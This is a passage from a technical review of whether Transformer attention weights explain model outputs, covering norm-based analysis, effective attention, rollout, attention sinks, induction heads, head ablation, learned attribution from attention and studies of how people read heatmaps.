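When Serrano and Smith (2019) erased the most heavily weighted item and the decision stayed the same, this counted against the claim that the decision depended on that item, but not against the claim that the item would have been enough to produce it. A heatmap does not distinguish between the two claims.

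The 2026 paper's main example is a US requirement that lenders give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds any alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A method that splits joint effects equally assigns 2 points each to short history and heavy use, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and enquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. The equal split may divide responsibility for the score fairly, but it is a poor guide to what the applicant should correct.

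### Training a model for faithful attribution

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses training to address the objection that deleting words produces unfamiliar texts. It defines scores as faithful if they predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes the model's input or internal state, and if training has prepared the model for that kind of change.

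Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, to meet such conditions. It learns by filling in masked words, so a masked word is a normal input for it. The researchers score the input words using integrated gradients with the mask's vector as the baseline, so the baseline meaningfully represents a missing word. But the method also uses blends of the mask's vector and each word's vector, which the model never receives as inputs in training.

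Explanations in terms of concepts have a stronger guarantee. Before the last layer, the model's hidden state is expressed as a sum of contributions from labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts and a remainder. Because the last layer is linear, each contribution to a word's score can be computed exactly. The definition treats the accuracy of the concept labels as a separate question.

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. They don't claim to explain every neuron or attention head. Although the model is built on a Transformer, none of its explanations uses attention weights as importance scores.

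## 2019 to 2025: why weight and contribution differ in Transformers

The 2019 dispute was mostly about recurrent classifiers, but attention weights are no easier to interpret in Transformers. A large weight can multiply a tiny vector. In a long text, different weights could have produced exactly the same output. After a few layers, the columns of a heatmap no longer stand for single words. Many heads also put most of their weight on a position that contributes almost nothing. Correcting for one of these problems leaves the others in place. In their 2023 talk, Jain and Wiegreffe concluded that attention was no longer very useful for explaining individual outputs, though it still mattered for understanding how Transformers work.

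### The size of the vector

In the three-position example, position 1 has a weight of 0.67, but its value is only (0.1, 0). Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measure what each position adds to the sum. They write the output of a head as

output = α₁f(x₁) + α₂f(x₂) + … + αₙf(xₙ)

f(x) = (xWᵥ + b)Wₒ

Here x is the hidden state at a position, Wᵥ and b turn it into a value vector, and Wₒ is this head's part of the matrix that combines the outputs of all the heads. A position's contribution is the length of αf(x), which equals the weight α times the length of f(x). The method is called norm-based analysis because a vector's norm is its length.

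The table applies it to the example, treating the three values as already transformed.

| Position | Attention weight | Vector | Length | Weight × length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.67 | (0.1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.24 | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.09 | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.09 |

Position 2 contributes about eight times as much as position 1, which has the darkest cell in the heatmap.

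The practical effect depends on how much the lengths vary in a trained model. Kobayashi and colleagues measured them in the 144 heads of BERT-Base on 992 Wikipedia passages. In an average head, the standard deviation of the lengths was 22% of their mean, so the correction is moderate for most words. But in the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

The correction is largest for a few special tokens, such as the marker at the start of BERT's input and the separator after each passage. For separators, the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69, so larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors. For ordinary tokens it was −0.06. BERT also gives common words shorter vectors than rare ones, while its attention weights hardly depend on how common a word is. It therefore reduces the contribution of words such as "the" mostly through vector length,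 which a heatmap of attention weights doesn't show.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested their measure on German-to-English translation by comparing a Transformer's attention with human word alignments. In the best layer, picking the source word with the largest weight gave an error rate of 29.8%, and picking the one with the largest weight × length gave 25.0%. The conventional aligner fast-align had a rate of 28.4%.

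To get these results, they had to pair each source word with the English word the decoder had just read. When they used the word the decoder was about to write, as a heatmap normally does, the best error rates were 47.7% and 41.4%. In the early layers, the heads were still attending to the source of the previous word, so the usual labels would be one position off. Koehn and Knowles had seen a similar shift in a German-to-English matrix, but their model was recurrent, so the cause may have been different.

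Norm-based analysis is also limited because it measures the length of each contribution but not its direction. If two positions contribute (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each contribution has length 1, but they cancel out. A short vector can matter more than a long one if later layers respond strongly to its direction. Norms describe one attention step more accurately than the weights do, but they do not show how later layers use the result.

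### Different weights, same output

Jain and Wallace had searched for different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that, when a text is long enough, different weights can give exactly the same output from a head, so the difference cannot affect anything later in the network.

The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose a text has n positions, and each value vector vᵢ contains d numbers. Now change each weight αᵢ by a small amount δᵢ. The output stays the same, and the weights still sum to one, if

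δ₁v₁ + δ₂v₂ + … + δₙvₙ = 0

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ = 0

The first line gives d equations, one for each number in the vectors, and the second gives one more. If n is larger than d + 1, there are more unknowns than equations, so a solution other than all zeros must exist. Softmax weights are always above zero, so one can make the changes small enough that no weight becomes negative.

The three-position example has three unknowns and three equations, and only one set of weights gives its output. Adding a fourth position with the value (1, 1), halfway between the second and third values, makes the weights no longer unique, because moving equal amounts of weight from positions 2 and 3 to position 4 leaves the output unchanged.

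| Heatmap | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | (0.91, 0.90) |
| B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | (0.91, 0.90) |

Heatmap A has dark cells at positions 2 and 3, and heatmap B has a single dark cell at position 4.

In BERT-Base and the base Transformer of 2017, each head's value vectors contain 64 numbers, so the result applies to texts of more than 65 tokens. With 128 tokens, the weights can vary in at least 63 independent directions without changing the head's output. The sentence about the tired animal has only 11 words, so just one set of weights fits the output unless the value vectors are redundant.

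Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. They call the rest effective attention. For this purpose they drop the requirement that the weights sum to one, which leaves one ineffective direction even in the three-position example:

20 × (0.1, 0) − 1 × (2, 1) + 1 × (0, 1) = (0, 0)

Removing this direction changes the weights from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.01, 0.28 and 0.06. The output is still (0.56, 0.33), even though position 1 has lost almost all its weight. Position 1 therefore hardly matters under effective attention, just as under norm-based analysis.

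The new weights sum to 0.35, and in other cases some would be negative, so they are no longer shares of a whole. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant called "efficient" attention, whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

One can object, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did to the 2019 search, that the model computed only one of the possible sets of weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that Brunner and colleagues analysed only the averaging of the values. A head also has to compute its weights from queries and keys, and the size of the key vectors limits which weights it can produce, so some of the alternatives may be impossible for a real head.

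This objection supports reading the heatmap as a record of what the head computed, but it doesn't help explain the model's answer. The answer would have been identical if the model had used heatmap B instead of heatmap A, so the difference between the two heatmaps can't be part of the reason for that answer.

### Mixing across layers

Brunner and colleagues measured how much contextualization weakens the link between a hidden state in BERT and its word. They computed how sensitive each hidden state was to each input word, then calculated what share of the total sensitivity was to the word at the same position. The median share fell from 30.6% after the first layer to 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth.

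The label still usually names the right word, although that word accounts for only a small part of what the vector contains. The sentences averaged 58 tokens, so an equal share for each token would have been under 2%. Even in the last two layers, the word in the label was the largest single contributor at about 70% of positions. A simple learned transformation could also identify the original word from the last layer's hidden state in 93% of cases.

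Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input words. The first, attention rollout, treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. It averages the heads in each layer and gives the residual connection, which carries a position's previous vector forward, half of the total:

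A = 0.5 × attention weights + 0.5 × identity matrix

The identity matrix links every position to itself with a weight of 1. Multiplying the matrices of successive layers gives the rollout, which is A₂A₁ for two layers.

The table shows an invented calculation for the text "not bad". Each cell gives the share from "not", followed by the share from "bad".

| Position | Layer 1 attention | Layer 1 with residual | Layer 2 attention | Layer 2 with residual | Rollout |
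| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "not" | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.80, 0.20 |
| "bad" | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.45, 0.55 |

Information from the word "not" can reach the final vector at "bad" by two routes:

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45

The first product is for the route through the hidden state at "not". The second is for the route through the hidden state at "bad", which already contained a lot of information from "not" after layer 1. A heatmap of layer 2 would show a weight of only 0.2 on "not".

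The second method, attention flow, treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, which is 0.1 for the route through "not" and 0.4 for the route through "bad", so the total is 0.5. The flow from the word "bad" is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. The two totals don't sum to one because each is a separate calculation. In larger networks routes can share a pipe, so finding the maximum flow takes a more elaborate algorithm.

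Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small Transformer that reads the start of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. They compared the results with gradients and with a "blank-out" score, which is the change in the prediction when an unknown-word token replaces a word. They also compared gradients with attention in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 100 sentences from a sentiment task. The table gives average rank correlations for the last layer.

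| Model and comparison | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verb prediction, blank-out | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Verb prediction, gradients | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| DistilBERT sentiment, gradients | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

On verb prediction, raw attention in the first layer had a blank-out correlation of 0.69, almost as high as that of rollout in the last layer. This fits the idea that mixing causes much of the problem, because the first layer's vectors still represent single words. But in DistilBERT neither method came close to matching the gradients, so mixing can't be the only cause.

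Rollout uses only attention weights, so it ignores the feed-forward networks and the lengths and directions of the vectors. It assumes that the residual connection always supplies half of the result, though the true share depends on the vectors. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout also gives the same scores whichever class the model predicts. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses the method but states that terms such as "information flow" refer to the rollout calculation, not to the exact changes in the hidden states.

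Rollout is also biased toward earlier positions in models that read from left to right. Every later position can draw on the first, which can draw only on itself. Suppose the second position splits its attention equally between the first position and itself in every layer. With the residual connection added, it keeps 75% of its own share in each layer. After 12 layers, rollout assigns 0.75¹², or about 3%, to the second position and 97% to the first, although no layer gave the first position more attention than the second. Abnar and Zuidema warn about this bias and recommend correcting for the number of positions each token can draw on.

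### Grammar heads and separators

The pictures of the tired animal suggested that some heads connect grammatically related words. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested this on a large number of newspaper sentences with grammatical annotations. They treated the word with the largest weight as a head's prediction and compared the results with the best rule of the form "always choose the word k places away". The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

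| Relation | Best head | Best fixed-distance rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Determiner and its noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and its verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Another head found an earlier mention of the same person or thing in 65% of cases, close to the 69% achieved by a system with handwritten rules. These results are much better evidence of what a head usually does than one well-chosen sentence. But no single head follows grammar as a whole, and on some grammatical relations the best head does no better than always picking the next word.

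But much of BERT's attention goes to positions with no grammatical role. In layers 6 to 10, over half goes to the separator tokens, which would receive less than 2% if attention were spread evenly over a typical passage. In the head that links direct objects to verbs, words other than nouns mostly attend to a separator. Clark and colleagues suggest that attending to a separator is a "no-op" (no operation), used when a head's usual function doesn't apply.

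The researchers considered whether separators collect a summary of the passage for other heads to read. If so, the separators' own attention should be spread over the passage, but more than 90% of it went to the separators themselves. The researchers also measured how much BERT's prediction error would change if the attention to separators changed. From layer 5 onwards, the effect was very small.

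Norm-based analysis shows that separator tokens contribute little in the heads that give them large attention weights, because their vectors are short there. In effective attention, the peak at the separators in the middle layers disappears.

Clark and colleagues ignored separators when they scored the heads, and omitted separators from one printed heatmap for clarity. That is sensible for studying grammar, but readers of that heatmap can't tell how much of the head's weight went to the separators.

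### Attention sinks

Language models that process text from left to right do something similar with the first token, as Vig noticed in GPT-2 in 2019. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) named such positions "attention sinks" while addressing a memory problem in long conversations. A model saves memory if it stores the keys and values of only the most recent tokens, but its predictions get much worse as soon as it discards those of the first few tokens.

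The researchers measured this in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, on the text of a book. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A value of 5 means roughly that the model is choosing among five equally likely tokens.

| Tokens the model can draw on | Perplexity |
| --- | --- |
| Latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| First 4 and latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks and latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

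Replacing the original opening words with line breaks worked almost as well as keeping them, and the model still gave the line breaks a lot of attention. The weight therefore depends mainly on the position, not on the word there. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to softmax, which makes a head's weights for each query sum to one even when nothing matches that query. The first tokens can absorb the surplus weight because every later position can attend to them.

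Removing a token that contributes so little does so much damage because the other weights grow until they sum to 1 again, as they did in Serrano and Smith's erasure tests. If the sink has a weight of 0.8 and a value of zero, removing it makes every other weight, and therefore the head's output, five times as large.

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if the first token's average weight exceeded 0.3. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, 99% of heads had a sink on ordinary text and 91% had one on random tokens. The first token's value vector was much shorter than the average for other tokens, while the direction of its key matched most queries. They then trained models of up to a billion parameters with sigmoid attention, which computes each weight separately and doesn't make the weights sum to one. No sinks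 appeared in these models, which is strong evidence that softmax is at least part of the cause.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, linked attention sinks to a few hidden-state values that can be 100,000 times larger than the others. These values stay nearly constant whatever the input, and attention concentrates on the tokens that have them.

### Why models might need a sink

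In 2025, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues proposed in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that attention sinks protect a model from mixing its information too much. Every attention step averages vectors, and after many steps the hidden states at different positions can become too similar to be useful. A head that puts its weight on a short vector at the first position adds almost nothing to the hidden states, so they stay distinct.

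To test this, the researchers changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through Gemma 7B, a Google language model. The change affected the hidden states at other positions much more when they removed the marker at the start of the text. This supports the theory, but removing the marker may also disrupt the model in other ways. In a small model trained with a marker at the start of every text, removing it raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56.

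The theory also predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Small models trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost none, and sinks became more common as the training texts got longer. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model gave the first token an average weight above 0.8, compared with 73% in the 70-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model. The last figure means that at least 62% of all attention in the largest model goes to the first token.

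One head in Gemma 7B clearly shows the switch between active and inactive states. The head puts its weight on the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and on the start marker otherwise. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker has the shortest.

In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proves that a head like this needs a sink. The task is to output the average of the preceding words at one "trigger" position and a vector of zeros everywhere else. Because softmax weights sum to one, a single-layer model can output zeros reliably only if the words' vectors are all close to zero or nearly all the weight is on a position whose vector is close to zero. If the words' vectors were all close to zero, the model couldn't output their average at the trigger, so it needs the second option, a sink. If the weights don't have to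 sum to one, a head can set them all to zero and needs no sink.

Language models can do without sinks if they have another way to switch a head off. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) multiplies the output of attention by a gate that depends on the query, much as the 2015 captioning model did. Models trained this way on 3.5 trillion tokens had no sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, also suppressed sinks without making language models worse at prediction. They found that besides switching heads off, sinks steer some heads towards nearby words. So sinks are probably a useful solution to a problem that softmax creates, rather than a requirement of language modelling.

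### Bright patches in the background

A Transformer for images divides a picture into small patches and treats each one as a token. Its attention maps often have bright spots in empty areas such as the sky. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found that these spots coincide with unusually long hidden states. In DINOv2, an image model from Meta, about 2% of the patches had hidden states roughly ten times as long as the rest.

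These patches held a lot of information, unlike BERT's separators. The researchers trained simple classifiers to name the type of aircraft in a photograph from the hidden state of a single patch. The classifiers were right 79% of the time with the unusual patches and 17% with ordinary ones. But a patch's own location and pixels were harder to recover from the unusual patches. The model seems to take patches that add little and reuse them to store information about the whole image. A patch of sky that looks bright in an attention map may therefore hold a vector that describes the aircraft.

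Darcet and colleagues solved this by adding a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image. The unusual patches disappeared and the attention maps became smoother. A program that locates objects using the model's hidden states improved from 35% to 55% on one dataset with DINOv2, but got slightly worse with OpenCLIP. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) confirmed several of the original claims but found that some do not hold for every model.

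In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang and Dravid (2025) traced the unusual patches to a small set of neurons. Moving these neurons' high activity to an extra token produced cleaner maps without retraining the model.

These results complicate the usual definition of a sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines sinks as tokens that receive high attention but carry little information. That definition fits the separators in BERT, but it fits the image patches only if "information" means what was originally in the patch. *BOS Summary* (2026) also cites recent work in which sinks carry structured, global information that affects a model's output.

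### Reading a dark first column

When a learner enters a sentence into a viewer for a language model and picks a head, the heatmap often has a dark stripe down the first column and is nearly blank elsewhere. The stripe would probably be there whether the text began with "The" or a line break, so it is weak evidence that "The" is important. It also appears in nearly every row, so it can't show what is relevant to any particular word. And in a model that processes text from left to right, the hidden state at the first position is computed from the first token alone, so it contains nothing from the rest of the sentence.

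A better reading is that the head adds little at most positions in this text. The first token is still useful, since removing it can ruin the model's predictions.

Hiding the first column makes the picture easier to read but can mislead in a different way. Suppose that in the row for "it", a head gives the first token a weight of 0.90, "animal" 0.06 and all the other words together 0.04. If a tool drops the first token and rescales the rest, "animal" gets 0.60, and a head that was mostly inactive appears to concentrate on the animal. The full heatmap can also mislead. If the first token's vector has a length of 0.05 and the vector at "animal" has a length of 2, their contributions are 0.045 and 0.12, so "animal" adds more to the output than the first token, even though its cell is paler.

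## 2021 to 2026: attention patterns combined with interventions

A head can give a large weight to a position that adds almost nothing to the head's output, so a heatmap shows at most part of how a model reaches its output. From 2021, researchers began to also examine why a head attends to a position and what it writes after reading from it, and they tested their explanations by removing or altering heads. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reconstruct the computations inside trained networks.

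### Where a head reads and what it writes

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied small language models with at most two attention layers and no feed-forward networks. Chris Olah, who had co-written the Distill article, led the project at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers rearranged the calculation of a head so that its four matrices form two pairs. Leaving aside the scaling of the scores, a head computes

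score that position i gives position j = xᵢ · (R xⱼ)

what position j contributes = αⱼ × (W xⱼ)

where x is a hidden state and αⱼ is an attention weight. R combines the query and key matrices and decides where the head reads. W combines the value and output matrices and decides what the head writes. A heatmap shows only the result of the first part. Two heads with the same R and different W would have identical heatmaps, even if one made the word it read more likely to come next and the other made it less likely.

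In a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues could turn both parts into tables with an entry for every pair of tokens. For a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, but the largest entries are often easy to understand. Most heads copied, meaning that attending to a token raised the probability of the same token.

The tables also explain some odd mistakes. Suppose a head attends from "in" or "at" back to an earlier "keep", which helps the model complete "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". The head's output depends only on "keep", so it makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely in both cases, and therefore also favors the wrong phrase "keep in bay". A heatmap would show a sensible link to "keep" each time, but wouldn't reveal the mistake.

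### Induction heads

Language models usually predict later parts of a text better than earlier ones, because the earlier text contains clues. Olah's group calls this in-context learning. One simple form uses repetition. If "Sally" followed "Aunt" earlier in a text, it is a good guess after the next "Aunt". Elhage and colleagues found heads in two-layer models that make B more likely to come next when a text contains A B … A, and named them induction heads.

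The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. The induction head in the second layer then compares its query, which represents A, with this copied information. The table uses invented weights for the text A B C D A.

| Position | What the previous-token head has added | Attention weight from the second A |
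| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Nothing useful | 0.01 |
| B | "A came before" | 0.96 |
| C | "B came before" | 0.01 |
| D | "C came before" | 0.01 |
| A (second) | "D came before" | 0.01 |

The heatmap row for the second A has a single dark cell, at B, and the head copies B into its prediction. Someone who saw only this row might think A and B are related in meaning. The cell for the first A is nearly blank, although that token is the reason the head attends to B. If another token replaced the first A, the key at B would no longer match the query. The previous-token head's heatmap is a stripe beside the diagonal, which doesn't show what the head's output is used for.

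For this reason, Elhage and colleagues describe induction heads as a case where attention patterns are both very informative and misleading. Gradients may also miss the first A, because once softmax has put nearly all the weight on B, a small change to the key hardly alters the weights.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested for induction heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* by giving models repeated sequences of random tokens, so that meaning and grammar could not link one token to the next. To qualify, a head has to attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, which a heatmap can show, and its output has to raise that token's probability.

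Passing this test shows what a head does, but not how much the model relies on it. To find that out, the researchers removed heads from trained models and measured in-context learning as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and 500th tokens. In small models without feed-forward networks, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads.

They also changed the architecture. A one-layer model normally can't form induction heads, because no earlier layer can pass along the previous token. The researchers let each head blend the key at every position with the key before it:

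new keyⱼ = g × keyⱼ + (1 − g) × keyⱼ₋₁

where g is a learned number between 0 and 1. One-layer models then acquired the in-context learning they had lacked, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training. This is good evidence that the shifted key is what matters, since the change supplies that and little else.

The evidence for large models was weaker. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their full-scale models, and considered their results only suggestive for models with feed-forward networks. Crosbie and Shutova later removed induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024). Removing even a few lowered performance on abstract pattern-recognition tasks by up to about 32%, bringing it close to random guessing.

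The simple account of induction heads is incomplete even in a two-layer model. The Alignment Forum post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested it by replacing everything the account treats as irrelevant with values from other texts. The simple account explained only 35% of the loss, which measures prediction error, while a somewhat more general account explained 89%.

### Removing heads

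Researchers had been removing heads since 2019. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) first looked for heads with recognizable patterns in translation models that had 48 encoder heads. Positional heads put their largest weight on the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time, and syntactic heads linked grammatically related words. One head in the first layer pointed to the rarest words in the sentence.

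They then multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training the encoder with a penalty for every gate that stayed open. On film and television subtitles, the model lost only 0.25 BLEU when 4 of the 48 heads remained. On a harder English–Russian dataset, it lost 0.15 BLEU when 10 remained. The positional and syntactic heads were pruned last, so the heads with readable patterns were also the most important to this model's performance.

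However, the rest of the encoder could adapt during this extra training. The experiment shows that a model can translate well with a few heads, but the original model may still have used the others.

Voita and colleagues also compared each head's typical largest weight with a separate estimate of its importance. The two mostly agreed, but the rare-word head was the most important in its layer even though its attention was spread out. Someone choosing heads by their darkest cells would probably have overlooked it.

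Another 2019 paper, *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, tested heads by setting their outputs to zero after training. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, most of BERT's 144 heads contributed little by this test. That review needs some care, because it also says Voita and colleagues found positional heads among the least important, the reverse of their result.

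Olsson and colleagues point out that removing one head at a time can also understate a head's importance if another head performs the same function. Serrano and Smith's erasure tests could likewise understate a sentence's importance if another sentence carried the same information.

### Why a head attends where it does

Saying that a model answered "Sally" because a head attended to "Sally" does not explain why the head attended to that position. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) addressed this gap in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They used a separately trained network to express each hidden state as a sum of features, which are directions that researchers label by the texts in which they are active. An attention score multiplies a hidden state on the query side by one on the key side, so it splits exactly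 into contributions from pairs of features, plus terms for a constant bias and for the part of the hidden states that the features don't capture.

Suppose "Sally" has a score of 5 and "Tom" has a score of 2. If 3 of Sally's points come from a feature for names of aunts and uncles, that feature explains why "Sally" gets about 20 times as much weight as "Tom" (e³ ≈ 20). Without it, the two names would get equal weight.

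Kamath and colleagues ran a similar test on a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and ends in "Aunt". They suppressed the aunt-and-uncle feature at "Sally", but only in the part of the calculation that determines where attention heads attend, so the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. Instead, the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts. This is much stronger evidence than a heatmap because the researchers changed the proposed cause of the attention, and both the attention and the answer changed.

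They had to alter about 3% to 10% of the model's heads, partly because other heads appeared to compensate. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, they needed to alter fewer than half as many.

A second case shows that the same dark cell can mean opposite things in different heads. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another group does so when they don't. In the yellow version, the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side. Attention to "banana" fell in the first group and rose in the second, and the answer changed to "No".

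These are selected case studies, and the method explains attention scores, not complete attention distributions. An attention weight also depends on the scores at competing positions. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those scores but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds the relevant features by a different method and also reports how much of each score those features leave unexplained.

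In May 2026, Anthropic researchers built this kind of analysis into an interactive viewer. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) shows heads on many texts, because a head's behaviour on one task can be a poor guide to what it does elsewhere. For example, a head previously studied for its role in measuring line width also links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, and the pieces of long words.

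Another head gave a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently unrelated "a" earlier in the text. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information from the name of a Zambian charity into the hidden state at "a". The researchers suspected that the later head responds to places that don't belong together. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries they tried, the median weight was 0.27.

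In 185 test sentences, each listing four cities in a country and one foreign city, the attention weight from the country's name to the foreign city was higher than to any other city 98% of the time. But many ordinary texts didn't fit the pattern clearly, and Luger and colleagues regard their account of this head as partial.

### Learning which heads to trust

People who use language models often want something simpler, such as which passages of a document a response depended on. Removing passages and rerunning the model can answer this, but it is slow. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use such removals to learn how far to rely on each head. Their method, AT2, gives a source the score

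score = θ₁a₁ + θ₂a₂ + … + θₙaₙ

where aₕ is the attention that head h gives the source, averaged over the tokens of the response, and θₕ is a learned coefficient for that head.

To learn the coefficients for a model, they blocked a random selection of sources 32 times in each of 2,000 examples. They then adjusted the coefficients until the scores predicted, as well as possible, how blocking each selection changed the probability of the original response. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but a new response then requires no further blocking.

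An invented case with two heads shows how the coefficients can reverse a ranking.

| | Passage 1 | Passage 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention from head 1 (coefficient 1.0) | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Attention from head 2 (coefficient 0.1) | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Plain average | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Weighted score | 0.18 | 0.61 |

On held-out examples, AT2 predicted the effects of removals better than averaged attention or gradients did. It performed about as well as fitting a separate model to each response, which takes at least 32 extra runs for each one. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as ones learned for the specific task. Keeping only the highest-scoring passages also improved answers on HotpotQA, a dataset where most of the supplied passages are irrelevant.

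These results support using attention weights as evidence, but not the ordinary heatmap, because the interventions determine how much each head counts. The method adds up separate effects, so its scores can't properly represent cases where either of two passages would be enough for an answer. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to images, using the attention from every head to predict what would happen if the model could not use a region.

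### A test on fake speech

*When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (Won, July 2026) shows why even a very consistent heatmap needs testing. It examines a detector for two kinds of fake speech, synthetic speech and replayed recordings of real voices. Six groups of hand-designed sound measurements supply the queries, and 13 layers of WavLM, a network trained on large amounts of speech, supply the keys and values. The heatmap therefore has six rows and 13 columns, and each column stands for a layer instead of a word.

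Won recomputed the average heatmap on 200 random resamplings of the recordings. The rank correlation between the resulting maps averaged 0.99, and the darkest cell was the same every time. Won then removed one layer at a time from the attention step and checked whether removing the layers with the most attention increased errors the most. In a separate test, Won removed the attention step's whole output. The error rates are measured at the setting where the detector accepts fake speech as often as it rejects genuine speech, known as the equal error rate.

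| | Replayed recordings | Synthetic speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation of attention with the increase in errors | 0.62 (p = 0.03) | −0.28 (p = 0.35) |
| Error rate of the full detector | 2.00% | 2.19% |
| Error rate without the attention output | 2.76% | 1.52% |

The heatmap was a fair guide to which layers the detector needed for replayed recordings, but it was no guide for synthetic speech, where the detector made fewer errors without the attention output. Won concludes that a stable map shows only that the network routes information consistently, not that the information helps detection.

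The positive result is better established than the negative one. Neighbouring WavLM layers contain similar information, so removing just one may have too little effect to measure, and Won accepts that this could explain the lack of correlation for synthetic speech. The test also counts only increases in errors. If a heavily weighted layer made many of the detector's answers worse, removing it would lower the error rate and the layer would look unimportant. Measuring how much the detector's output changed, for better or worse, would distinguish such a layer from one that has little effect.

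Both correlations are based on attention averaged over many recordings, from one detector trained once. So even the correlation of 0.62 can't show that the heatmap for a single replayed recording explains the detector's decision about that recording.

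## 2022 to 2026: studies of people who learn from or rely on attention pictures

Removing a head or a layer can show whether a heatmap describes a model accurately, but not what people conclude from the heatmap. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested whether attention maps help people judge when to trust an image classifier. They recruited 180 people from a university's psychology subject pool, none with a background in computer vision, deep learning or language processing, and randomly assigned them to nine groups.

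Every group saw images, mostly from a collection of bird photographs, with the predictions of VGG-16, a convolutional network. Five groups also saw heatmaps, each group's made with a different method. Three groups received other kinds of explanation, such as how much a concept like stripes mattered to the prediction, or what change to the image would have changed the prediction. The last group received no explanation.

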